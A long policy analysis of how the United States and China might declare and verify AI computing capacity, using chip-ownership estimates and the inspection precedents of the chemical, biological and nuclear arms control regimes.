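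Epoch AI starts with estimates of how many chips each manufacturer sold, then attributes them to owners. Nvidia doesn't publish its customers' orders, but it has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for around half of its data centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated each company's share. For example, they attribute about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, which is about 21% of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI assigns Microsoft a similar share of the chips.

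Epoch AI then checked the results against the companies' capital spending. The analysts' figures implied that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia would have received a smaller share of Meta's fast-growing capital spending, which seemed unlikely during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%.

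These are careful estimates, but nobody has followed the chips from the factory to their owners. Meta is a rare case where an estimate can be compared with a company's own figure. In January 2024 it said it planned to buy 340,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, that year. The research firm Omdia later estimated that Meta had acquired 224,000. Meta never confirmed whether it met its goal, so the difference of 116,000 chips could be due to an error by Omdia or a change of plan by Meta.

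Epoch AI locates data centres by searching public sources for candidates and confirming the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. Cooling equipment is the best visual sign that a large building is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. They note that Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a wider search would probably find much more than 15%.

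A Harvard-led study covered by Grist found 403 hyperscale data centres in the United States. The 142 in Virginia used about 15% of the electricity sold in the state. Virginia's largest electricity supplier estimated that data centres bought 28% of the electricity sold by its Virginia subsidiary. The utility clearly knows about a lot of demand that the study's catalogue leaves out, though the study excluded smaller data centres and the two percentages cover slightly different customers.

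### Renters, and American chips abroad

Better satellite images and more permits would not show who rents the chips. Large contracts, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Oracle, are public, but most customers' identities are not. The cloud company has contracts, bills and records of use, but if it sells capacity through a reseller, it may know only the reseller. Officials would then have to follow the chain of contracts to the final user.

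The same problem is more serious abroad, where American companies own chips that Chinese customers can use. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use about as much compute remotely as Epoch AI thinks they own. ChinaTalk didn't say how much of the remote compute belongs to American companies, and a satellite image of a data centre in Malaysia can't show who owns the chips inside. A Chinese company may also rent through a subsidiary in a third country, in which case the cloud company's records might not show a Chinese customer.

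The two governments could easily count these chips twice or not at all. Oracle and ByteDance are both linked to the Johor cluster. If Oracle owns the chips there, Washington would count them in a declaration based on ownership but not in one based on territory. Beijing would count them only if it had to declare the chips that Chinese companies use. For a consistent total, both governments would need to list overseas chips separately and name the owner and user.

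BIS's reporting rule might have supplied the first half of that list. It applied to American companies and their foreign branches and had no exemption for clusters in other countries, though it was less clear about subsidiaries incorporated abroad. The customer-identification rule might have supplied part of the second half. Without either rule, the US government has to ask the cloud companies, which now have less reason to be frank because, under the limits of November 2026, a company that reported a Chinese customer could be reporting its own violation. The government might have to offer American companies the same kind of amnesty that China would want for its smuggled chips.

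### What Washington could declare today

Without new reports from companies, the United States could declare an estimate of its total compute, a breakdown for the largest owners and a list of the best-known sites. Officials could improve on Epoch AI's figures with export records and whatever BIS learned from its 2024 survey, but much of the declaration would still be estimated. A government ought to be able to vouch for a formal declaration, and the United States could not honestly say that this one was complete.

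BIS could get much better data with a new survey under the Defense Production Act, asking each owner for its sites, chip models, chip counts, power supply and largest customers, including those abroad. Five companies own 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks, so BIS could cover most of the American stock with a few dozen questionnaires. If BIS took as long to send them as it did in 2023 and 2024, and gave companies 30 days to answer, it would have a usable list in about four months. Beijing would probably need only a few weeks for a basic declaration.

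The Act is also more suitable than EIA's survey because it allows the government to release companies' answers, though only if the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence. A president could argue that knowing China's compute served American defence, and that Washington needed to give Beijing this list to obtain a Chinese one. Companies might reply in court that Congress passed the Act to help supply the armed forces, not to inform a rival. The president's argument is untested, so a president who wanted a lasting agreement would be wise to ask Congress for explicit authority.

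Inspections would need further authority. The Act lets American officials inspect premises, subject to constitutional limits on searches, but it doesn't mention foreign inspectors.

BIS could also use the Act to check whether the owners' reports were complete, by asking Nvidia, AMD and other chip designers for their sales by customer. If a company had bought more chips than it reported, the rest might be in storage, resold, scrapped or in an unreported data centre. Chinese negotiators could do a rougher check themselves using Nvidia's published revenue, but they would need the sales records to trace a gap to a particular owner.

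## The Chemical Weapons Convention in private American plants

Foreign inspectors already visit private American factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The convention bans chemical weapons but lets companies make chemicals for peaceful purposes, even if those chemicals could also be used in weapons. Governments must therefore declare the plants involved and open many of them to inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague. Soviet inspectors began watching the gates of a missile plant in Utah in 1988, but the convention reached hundreds of ordinary companies. The convention is probably the closest American precedent for declaring privately owned compute.

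### What a company has to report

A plant's duties depend on which chemicals it makes and how much. Schedule 1 of the convention lists chemicals that countries have developed or used as weapons. Schedules 2 and 3 list toxic chemicals and weapon ingredients. Industry makes those in Schedule 2 in modest amounts and those in Schedule 3 in bulk. A fourth category, unscheduled organic chemicals, includes a broad range of ordinary products. Plants that make them matter because their equipment could also make toxic chemicals.

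The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* gives the amounts above which an American plant is open to inspection, and OPCW (2025) gives the worldwide numbers for 2024.

| Category | Yearly amount that opens a plant to inspection | Longest routine visit | Plants open to inspection worldwide | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams | Set by agreement | 28 | 11 |
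| Schedule 2 | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 96 hours | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes | 24 hours | 374 | 10 |
| Unscheduled | 200 tonnes | 24 hours | 4,441 | 137 |

Some plants have to declare their production but make too little to be inspected. For example, a company must report a Schedule 3 chemical if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, but inspectors can visit only if the plant makes more than 200 tonnes.

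The company files its form with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that later tried to make companies report AI clusters. According to the bureau's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, a Schedule 2 declaration takes about 12 hours and one for unscheduled chemicals about five, though these estimates come from a trial with nine companies. BIS needs only three full-time employees to check the forms and send them to the State Department, which forwards them to the OPCW along with declarations from other departments.

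The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a review of the first five years, found that head offices sometimes filled in the declaration forms from sales figures, although the treaty requires figures for what the plant produced. A cloud company could easily make a similar mistake by declaring all the chips it had bought, including those still in a warehouse.

Companies also disagreed with inspectors about where a plant site ended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* explains that a site is the area under one operator's control, whoever owns it. A site usually ends at the fence, but a large chemical complex may contain several sites. Data centres would need a similar rule because one company may own a building, another run the chips and a third rent them.

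### From the notice to the final report

The OPCW chooses which Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants to inspect at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site. For Schedule 2 plants, it also considers how dangerous the chemical is and what earlier inspections found. It then notifies the State Department, which writes to the company. BIS asks the company whether it consents to the inspection and offers to send a team ahead to help it prepare.

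The inspectors arrive with a copy of the plant's declaration, and an American host team led by BIS escorts them. In 2006 the host team usually had six to eight members, plus an FBI representative required by law. The company first briefs the inspectors for up to three hours, which doesn't count towards the inspection's time limit. They then tour the site, follow the production lines and read the records supporting the declaration.

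At a Schedule 2 plant, the inspectors also draw up a material balance. The opening stock plus the amount produced should equal the amount transferred plus the closing stock. If a plant started the year with 20 tonnes, made 100 and shipped 90, it should have 30 left. Small differences are normal, because some material becomes waste or stays behind in drums, but the company has to explain them. The inspectors also compare the records of selected batches with the yearly totals.

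It's harder to show that a plant is not secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals. BIS advises companies to point out that their plants lack warning signs such as military guards, blast protection, emergency shelters and unusually resistant metals in the equipment. But many American plants have alarms, protective clothing and enclosed control rooms for ordinary safety reasons, and a company may have to explain these too.

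Throughout the visit, the company and BIS can limit what the inspectors see. They may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers, black out irrelevant parts of records or plan a route that avoids a sensitive area. The company can withhold even confidential information that inspectors need, if it proves the same fact another way. It has to identify its secrets beforehand, because BIS doesn't treat anything else as confidential.

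At the end of an inspection, the inspectors present a draft of their findings. The host team and the company check it for errors, and the leaders of both teams sign it. The OPCW sends its final report about two weeks after the inspectors return. No plant passes or fails, but a report can record an "uncertainty", meaning a question the inspectors could not settle.

During several early inspections in the United States, in 2000 and 2001, inspectors asked to enter randomly chosen buildings outside the declared plants, and the host teams refused. Steve Goldman, whose office at the Commerce Department hosted the inspections, argued in a 2002 speech that the treaty allowed such access only to clear up a specific ambiguity. He said the OPCW's staff had accepted that the dispute was about access rules, not suspected cheating. The dispute ended when inspectors began giving reasons for their requests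 and the Americans began granting appropriate access.

Goldman was defending his own side, and the inspectors had good reason to want to choose buildings at random, because a cheat would be unlikely to put banned production in a declared building. But Goldman was right that the inspectors had no agreed method for showing that a site contained no Schedule 1 chemicals, so nobody could say how many buildings they would have needed to inspect.

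### How many plants, and how often

In early 2006, more than 640 American plant sites had to file declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and 97% of them were open to inspection. The Bureau of Industry and Security had by then hosted 67 inspections since the first in May 2000. It reached its hundredth around the end of 2008.

The latest figures come from the supporting statement BIS prepared in 2025. They cover one unspecified year, in which there were 21 inspections and 654 declarations, reports and notices. (BIS gives a total of 675 filings, but that seems to include the inspections.) About three quarters of the filings concerned unscheduled chemicals. BIS doesn't give a current number of sites, and it can't be inferred from the filings because one site can submit several. If the number is still near 640, a typical site can expect an inspection about once in 30 years, though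 Schedule 2 plants should expect them more often.

These visits are cheap. Companies reported an average cost of $11,928 per inspection, and the government spent another $24,731. The company figure may be too low, because BIS also estimates that each visit takes 577 hours of work, which would cost about $32,600 at the hourly wage it uses elsewhere in the document.

The inspections seem good at finding mistakes in declarations. Of the 200 industrial inspections worldwide in 2024, none ended in an uncertainty, but in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. In another three, they found that they were visiting plants that were not subject to inspection, because of errors in the declarations.

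Trade records are much less consistent. When the OPCW compared exporting and importing countries' declarations for 2023, they didn't match for 567 of the 807 larger transfers. Most of these discrepancies are probably bookkeeping errors, since 89 countries were involved and the OPCW doesn't describe them as violations. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records for servers is therefore weaker evidence of smuggling than it may seem.

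Syria's declaration shows how much a government can leave out. By the end of 2024, after years of questions from a special OPCW team, Syria had amended its initial declaration 20 times, adding a weapons production plant and four research facilities. Even then the OPCW would not call the declaration accurate and complete. Routine visits to declared factories could not have shown whether it was.

### Consent and warrants

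The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches, and it still applies when a treaty requires the search. Congress therefore had to find a lawful way to let inspectors into plants that were not suspected of any violation.

The Supreme Court had already dealt with this problem in cases about safety inspections. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), it ruled that a city housing inspector needed a warrant if the occupant refused entry. But a judge could issue the warrant without evidence of a violation at that address, as long as the inspection followed reasonable general standards. The Court applied the same rule to business premises in *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), it also required warrants for workplace safety inspections, and accepted that a neutral plan for choosing sites could justify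 one.

Officials can inspect a few closely regulated industries without a warrant. The Supreme Court put junkyards in this group in *New York v. Burger* (1987). In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it refused to add hotels and noted that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Data centres have less of a history of close regulation than hotels, so a compute inspection law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it provided for warrants.

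The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 governs treaty inspections of private American chemical plants. Under the U.S. Code, a company may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason". The government then asks a judge for an administrative warrant, normally without the company present. It has to show that the plant is subject to reporting and routine inspection, and that the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures. For most plants, it also has to show that the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year. Inspections of Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants may not exceed 20 a year across the country. Obstructing a legally authorized inspection is illegal.

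Besides making cheating riskier, random selection therefore gives the judge a neutral reason why the inspectors are visiting this plant and not another.

The law sets a much stricter standard for challenge inspections, in which one member state accuses another of breaking the treaty and requests a visit to a particular site, declared or not. If the site's owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. No state requested a challenge inspection in 2024.

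A compute agreement with the same rule would be a weak test of whether declarations were complete. Suppose Chinese analysts used satellite images and power permits to find an undeclared data centre in Arizona. If the owner refused entry, American officials would have to persuade a judge, largely on Chinese evidence, that an American company had probably broken the law. If they failed, the United States would be unable to keep its promise to China.

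### Protecting trade secrets

The 1998 act keeps inspectors away from financial, pricing, personnel and research data, and from sales data other than shipment data, unless the convention requires access. It also exempts companies' confidential information from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The government can give this information to the OPCW and, in some cases, to other member states, congressional committees and law enforcement agencies. Officials and OPCW inspectors who disclose it unlawfully face penalties.

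Congress also had a constitutional reason for caution. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. If the government reveals a secret it promised to protect, it may owe the company compensation.

The act's most useful feature for a compute declaration is that it keeps company data from the public but lets the government send them abroad. The law behind EIA's proposed data centre survey wouldn't let the government send data abroad without companies' consent, but Congress could pass a law for compute modelled on the chemical act.

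Export controls would need an exception too. According to the 2006 review, American export rules let chemical companies show controlled data to OPCW inspectors, but companies need State Department approval to share technology on the separate military list. Without a similar exception for compute, a company might break the law by explaining its newest servers to a Chinese inspector.

### A late start and two exceptions

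The United States signed the convention in January 1993 and ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. Governments then had 30 days to submit their first industry declarations, but the United States submitted its own in March 2000, almost three years late.

Congress took 18 months of that time to pass the 1998 act, and President Bill Clinton took another eight to assign the work to the Commerce Department. BIS then took six months to write the rules. The Federal Register (1999) published them on 30 December, and companies submitted the first declarations about two months later. Almost all of the delay came before companies had a legal duty to report.

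A similar delay would do more damage to a compute agreement. If compute grew as fast as China's official total did in the year to September 2026, it would increase almost 14-fold in 35 months. Each side would also be reluctant to open its sites while waiting for the other's legislature to act. BIS complained in 2006 that late declarations by other countries undermined confidence in the treaty and put compliant countries at a disadvantage, because inspectors could visit only the plants that governments had declared.

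The 1998 act also contains two exceptions that favour the United States. One lets the president refuse any inspection that he decides could threaten national security. The convention gives governments no such general right, so a refusal that is legal under American law could still breach the convention. A president would be most likely to use this power against a challenge inspection.

Under the act's other exception, samples that inspectors collect in the United States may not go to a foreign laboratory. Analysis is more convincing when the accused government has no control over it. By the end of 2024 the OPCW had approved 30 laboratories in 25 countries to test environmental samples. The restriction has probably made little practical difference at industrial plants, because inspectors took samples there only six times worldwide in 2024.

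China would probably not accept such exceptions for the United States alone. If both governments had them, each could keep the other out of its most important data centres without admitting to a violation. The United States went further in 2001, when it rejected a protocol for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

### Why chemical companies cooperated

Goldman said that the convention would never have taken effect without the support of the international chemical industry. Companies had a strong commercial reason to support it. From April 2000, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so American exporters would have lost customers if the United States had stayed out. BIS still justifies its forms by arguing that trade restrictions would cost companies far more than the paperwork.

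Companies also helped to shape the rules. Before the programme began, BIS tested its forms on the nine companies and held mock inspections at one Schedule 1 and one Schedule 2 facility. The mock inspections showed companies what an inspector would see while there was still time to change the procedure. In response to companies' comments, BIS added clearer definitions and flow charts to its instructions and set up a telephone hotline. Inspections cost companies an average of about $24,000 in 2006, less than half of what BIS had predicted in 1999.

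Companies can still object. BIS has to help certify to Congress every year that the treaty doesn't harm their legitimate business, so it asked for comments on the treaty's effects (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). When BIS asked for comments in March 2025 on renewing its forms, it received none, which suggests that most companies no longer mind the reporting much.

American cloud companies have no comparable reason to support compute declarations, because they can buy chips and sell computing time without an agreement with China. Chip designers might be more interested if an agreement let them sell more to Chinese customers, but the November 2026 limits moved American policy in the opposite direction. Without a commercial reward, Washington would probably have to compel the companies or rely on their own worries about an unrestrained AI race.

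### From chemical plants to data halls

Most steps of the chemical system have a plausible equivalent for compute, but some would work better than others.

| Chemical plant | Data centre | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes produced in a year | Number and rated speed of chips at a site | Well for size, poorly for risk |
| Site under one operator's control | Halls under one operator's control | Well, if tenants appear separately |
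| Material balance | Chips installed, delivered and removed | Better than for chemicals |
| Walk along the production line | Walk through the data hall | Well for counting chips, poorly for seeing their use |
| Chemical sample | Chip identities and usage logs | Well for identities, less well for logs |
| Covered equipment and logged-off computers | Covered labels and hidden customer names | Poorly if inspectors have to check use |

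The convention sets lower thresholds for more dangerous chemicals. A plant can make 200 tonnes of an unscheduled chemical a year before inspectors may visit, but only 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical. Compute has no equivalent of Schedule 1, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or recommend films. Negotiators could set a lower threshold for large groups of closely linked chips, which are more useful for training, but the difference in risk would be far less clear than it is between chemicals.

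Inspectors could check quantities of chips more accurately than quantities of chemicals, which can evaporate or stick to the inside of a drum. If a site declared 40,000 chips, then received 15,000 and removed 5,000, it should have 50,000. Chip makers can identify each chip individually, so inspectors could also read the identities of a random selection and compare them with the delivery records.

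Inspectors would have more trouble finding out what the chips had been doing. A chemical plant needs suitable equipment to make nerve agents, and a sample may reveal traces of a banned product. A chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that served a chatbot. The evidence would be in usage logs, which the operator keeps and could alter. Logging off a computer in a chemical plant hides business data that inspectors rarely need, but doing so in a data hall could hide the evidence they came to check.

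Much of the information on those computers also belongs to the cloud company's thousands of customers, who have not agreed to an inspection. A chemical company, by contrast, can decide which of its own secrets to show. In *Patel*, Los Angeles hotels successfully challenged a rule that made them show their guest registers to the police on demand, with no chance of a prior review. A cloud company could make a similar argument about its customer list. The chemical act's exclusions for sales and research data would not help, because a declaration of use would need customers' names and details of training runs.

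Annual reporting would also be too slow for data centres. Chemical plants often make much the same products from one year to the next, and BIS has a special form for companies with nothing new to report. But the Zhengzhou cluster doubled in a single expansion, and a declaration filed the month before would have been badly out of date for almost a year. Quarterly reports, which BIS proposed for AI clusters in 2024, and a duty to report large deliveries between filings would work better.

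The choice of agencies would affect how frank companies were. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has experience hosting foreign inspectors and checking on goods abroad. In the 2025 fiscal year, it completed 1,840 checks on the users of American exports in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. But BIS also polices chip exports, and it reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025. Even the chemical act lets law enforcement agencies use confidential information to enforce other laws, so copying it would not make cloud companies more willing to name Chinese customers.

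Chemical companies' data go to an international organisation whose staff need security clearance to see them. A compute agreement between two countries might have no such organisation, and American companies would then send their data directly to the Chinese government. The two governments could create a joint secretariat or ask an existing international body to hold the declarations, but they would first have to agree on who worked there and what each government could see.

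## The biological protocol and nuclear inspections: limits the United States set

The United States opened hundreds of private chemical plants to foreign inspectors, but it has been more cautious about inspections in biology and nuclear technology. In 2001 it rejected a verification system for biological weapons, partly because inspections might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. In 2009 it accepted inspections of civilian nuclear sites, but kept the right to exclude anything of direct importance to national security. The two cases suggest which parts of a compute declaration American companies and defence officials would resist.

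### The draft protocol for biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol to add one, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise text.

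Under Toth's text, governments would have declared certain facilities, including some that worked on defences against biological attack or handled listed microbes and toxins. Inspectors would then have made "transparency visits" to a random sample of the declared facilities. The hosts could have used safeguards to protect information unrelated to the ban.

Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, rejected the draft biological weapons protocol in Geneva on 25 July 2001 and ruled out supporting even an amended version (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) called this a "double rejection" because Washington had also refused to negotiate further on any agreement of the kind. The talks collapsed that summer.

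Mahley's main objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, and for economic reasons companies make them in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Governments could therefore declare all such plants, and an undeclared one would look suspicious. But he argued that almost any biological facility of some size could switch to weapons work. He said the United States had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that their number and locations changed often.

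The protocol would have covered only some of these facilities, and inspectors would have visited only some of those. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities and declares 500, and inspectors visit five. They would see one facility in 2,000, and a government with a secret weapons programme would put it among the 9,500 undeclared ones. Mahley added that most visits would take place in the countries least likely to be developing weapons, because those countries had most of the world's biological industry.

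He said American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information. He didn't explain in the speech how they reached that conclusion, so it is hard to assess.

### What companies and defence laboratories stood to lose

PhRMA, the trade association of the large American drug companies, feared that the protocol would reveal business secrets, unfairly damage companies' reputations and bring expensive new rules. According to an abstract from NCJRS, a US government reference service, PhRMA also wanted any monitoring to respect due process and the presumption of innocence.

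Mahley raised the first two of these concerns in his speech. He said a plant's total capacity could reveal the size of a company's market and its likely profits, and the arrangement of its equipment could show how the company produced more efficiently than its rivals. A company could hide this information from inspectors, but a competitor or a hostile government might then accuse it of hiding a weapons programme. Even if the company cleared its name, it might already have lost business.

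Visits can reveal too little to catch cheats and still expose honest companies' secrets. A visitor can see the size of a fermentation tank, which may be a commercial secret, but cannot tell by looking at the tank what was in it last month.

The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme that any country in the talks had described. Mahley argued that declaring all of this work would put sensitive information at risk, but that exemptions would let other countries hide weapons research in facilities they did not have to declare.

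The overlap between PhRMA's concerns and Mahley's speech suggests that the industry influenced the decision, but it doesn't show how much. The government might have refused over biodefence alone. Mahley also objected that some delegations wanted trade concessions in return for accepting checks. One had demanded that members dissolve their separate export control arrangements once the protocol took effect. China could make a similar demand about export controls on AI chips, and the United States would probably resist it just as firmly.

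### The replies to Mahley

Three British scholars who supported the protocol, Pearson, Dando and Sims, published a rebuttal titled *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol: A Huge Mistake Based on Illogical Assessments* (2001). James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, had made a more modest case to a House subcommittee two weeks before the rejection. He accepted that the protocol was clearly imperfect but thought that completing it would still make the United States safer, according to the hearing report that accompanies Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

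The disagreement was partly about what a declaration is for. If its purpose is to find secret weapons programmes, Mahley's arithmetic is a serious objection. But an incomplete list can still be useful to intelligence agencies. If they found a large laboratory that a government should have declared but hadn't, they would have grounds to demand an explanation. Mahley accepted this reasoning for chemical plants. It works less well in biology, where a cheat could choose a type of facility that the rules didn't cover.

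The talks might have failed even without the American decision, since the delegations were still far apart on export controls. The Acronym Institute reported that some diplomats suspected their colleagues of rushing to endorse Toth's text to "score cheap points" before the expected American announcement. Governments' public support for the protocol is therefore weak evidence that they would have opened their own laboratories. Similarly, if a government endorses compute declarations while expecting its rival to refuse, its endorsement is weak evidence that it would make them itself.

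### Why a nuclear power let inspectors in

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, are exempt. Countries without weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, so the United States volunteered its civilian facilities for inspection under an agreement that took effect in 1980.

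That agreement mainly covered declared nuclear material. In 1991 the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme showed that inspectors also needed better ways to find undeclared activities. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which countries declare more and inspectors can visit more places at short notice. The United States signed its own version in June 1998, again voluntarily, to encourage other countries to do the same.

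It then took 11 years to produce a declaration. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the main dates:

- May 2002: President George W. Bush sent the protocol to the Senate.
- March 2004: the Senate approved it.
- December 2006: Congress passed the law to carry it out.
- February 2008: Bush ordered federal agencies to start collecting the information.
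- July 2009: the United States submitted its first declaration, six months after the protocol took effect.

Collecting and reviewing the information took only the last 17 months. As with the chemical declarations, most of the delay came before anyone had told companies to report.

Companies now report to the Commerce Department quarterly or annually, depending on the activity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, lists the subjects of these reports, which include research on nuclear fuel, uranium mining, the manufacture of specialised equipment, and exports. Federal agencies combine and review the reports, and Congress gets 60 days to examine the draft declaration before it goes to the IAEA.

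China accepted much less than the United States. Its Additional Protocol took effect in March 2002, almost seven years before the American one, but covers only activities carried out with or for countries that have no nuclear weapons. It also leaves out every article that would let inspectors visit sites under the protocol, according to *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009). The United States could tolerate this imbalance because it was trying to set an example for countries without nuclear weapons, not to strike a bargain with China. It would be much less likely to accept a similar imbalance in a compute agreement with China.

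### The national security exclusion

The American protocol copies the full text of the IAEA's model and adds what officials call the national security exclusion. The United States applies the protocol except where this would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to places or information associated with them. Where it admits inspectors, it can still use security reasons to restrict what they see. The model allows such restrictions only for safety reasons or to protect commercial secrets and information that could help others make nuclear weapons.

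Federal agencies decide when to use the exclusion, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a State Department analysis of the protocol. They don't have to justify the decision to the IAEA or other countries. Uribe and colleagues found that the exclusion protects everything under the Defense Department's control, and that in theory the United States could use it to block all visits under the protocol.

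The exclusion covers declarations as well as inspections. Under the U.S. Code, the government will not declare any location, information or activity of direct national security significance. The IAEA therefore does not know how much the U.S. list leaves out. A certification published by the White House shows that, before a draft goes to Congress, the president must certify that every agency with a national security interest in a listed site has examined the entry.

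Congress also limited environmental sampling, in which inspectors look for traces of nuclear work over a wide area. This is one of the few methods that can reveal an undeclared site. Under the U.S. Code, the president can allow it in the United States only after finding, among other things, that it would help the IAEA detect secret activities elsewhere, in a country without nuclear weapons.

Despite this vetting, the Government Printing Office mistakenly posted the 266-page draft of the first declaration on its website in May 2009. The draft included a diagram of part of a building in Tennessee where the government stores highly enriched uranium. It carried the IAEA's confidentiality marking, which has no legal force in the United States, and its cover letter labeled it "Sensitive but Unclassified", a term that some offices did not understand.

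The agencies told GAO that the leak had apparently done no damage, since most of the information was already public, but that compiling it in one document had made it sensitive. In its commentary *GAO*, the Federation of American Scientists found it surprising that the auditors accepted this argument when the release had caused no harm. Officials would probably make the same argument about a list of American data centres, even if outsiders could already find most of the sites one by one.

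### How often inspectors came

The United States declared more than 370 activities under the protocol in 2011, according to *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires Robert A. Wood to the 2015 Review Conference* (2012). It hosted only two of the protocol's short-notice visits in the previous two years. At that rate, inspectors would take more than three centuries to visit every declared activity, while a typical American chemical plant waits roughly 30 years for an inspection. The IAEA made 149 such short-notice visits worldwide in 2019, including 33 in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*.

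Inspectors have used the older agreement more. According to a later American working paper published by the United Nations, they had carried out almost 800 inspections in the United States since 1980, or about 25 a year. Many took place at sites holding material the government had permanently removed from weapons programmes. The IAEA can choose among nearly 300 eligible facilities, but it picks very few. When it chooses sites in a country with nuclear weapons, it considers whether its inspectors would gain useful experience with new methods or equipment.

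The IAEA has little reason to do more. Inspections exist mainly to stop countries from secretly acquiring nuclear weapons, and everyone knows that the United States already has them. World Nuclear News' *US Additional Protocol enters into force* called the American protocol "largely symbolic" for this reason. The same fact also explains why other countries could accept such a broad exclusion. They weren't relying on the declaration to limit American weapons, so a missing site did them little harm. In a compute agreement, however, China would rely on the American declaration to show how much computing capacity the United States had.

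### Do data centres resemble laboratories or reactors?

The largest data centres resemble nuclear sites more than biological facilities in number and visibility, but the reverse is true of what goes on inside them.

| | Biological facilities | Civilian nuclear sites | Large data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the United States | Thousands, perhaps tens of thousands | Nearly 300 facilities eligible for inspection | 403 hyperscale sites; about 1,400 of at least 1 MW |
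| Pace of change | Fast | Slow | Fast |
| Federal oversight before declarations | Varied | Licences or direct government control | No comprehensive register |
| Ease of recognition from outside | Low | High | High for the largest |
| Ease of telling permitted from forbidden use | Low | Higher, because inspectors can measure nuclear material | Low |

Mahley's argument about numbers would therefore be weak against a declaration that covered only large sites. The 403 hyperscale data centres in the Harvard-led study roughly match the number of nuclear activities that the United States already declares every year, and five companies own most of the chips. An undeclared 100-megawatt site would be suspicious, much as an undeclared plant making chemical weapon ingredients would be.

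His argument gets stronger as the threshold falls. A few hundred chips can fit in an ordinary server room, and an agreement that tried to cover every such room would face the problem he described in biology. Negotiators could leave out small sites if they were confident that these couldn't be combined to do the work of a large one. They would have to revise the threshold as chips and training methods improved.

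The drug companies' worry about capacity also applies to compute, though less strongly. From a count of a company's chips, rivals could infer how much demand it expects and how large a model it could train. But large technology companies often publicise their capacity to impress customers and investors, as Meta did in January 2024 when it announced its plans for Nvidia chips. They would have stronger grounds to object to visits that revealed the layout of their networks and cooling, and stronger still to declaring what each customer was doing.

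American companies are therefore more likely to accept a declaration of sites and chip counts than a declaration of how the chips are used. But nuclear companies were already used to federal licences and inspectors when the Additional Protocol was introduced, whereas most data centre owners would be reporting their chips to the federal government for the first time, so that it could inform China.

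### Leaving out defence and intelligence work

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would almost certainly demand an exclusion from any compute declaration. The simplest exclusion would cover data centres that do only government work. Inspectors could stay outside the fence, as they do at nuclear weapons sites, and satellites could still give China a rough idea of a site's size.

Shared data centres would be harder to deal with. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and the same kind of chip can serve a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day. An exclusion for every hall where defence work might run could remove large commercial sites from the declaration, while an exclusion for only the chips doing defence work at the time could change in size every hour. Uribe and colleagues noted that even nuclear sites needed special preparation where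 civilian and military activities overlapped.

A small exclusion could hide a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers held about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Excluding 5% of that would leave about 700,000 undeclared, compared with the roughly 1 million that all Chinese companies owned.

The exclusion would also weaken the best test of whether a declaration is complete, which is to compare it with chip makers' sales records. If the exclusion followed the nuclear model, Washington could respond to Chinese questions about a gap by saying that the missing chips were doing defence work, without offering proof. That might be true, but Washington could give the same answer if a company had used the chips to train an undeclared commercial model.

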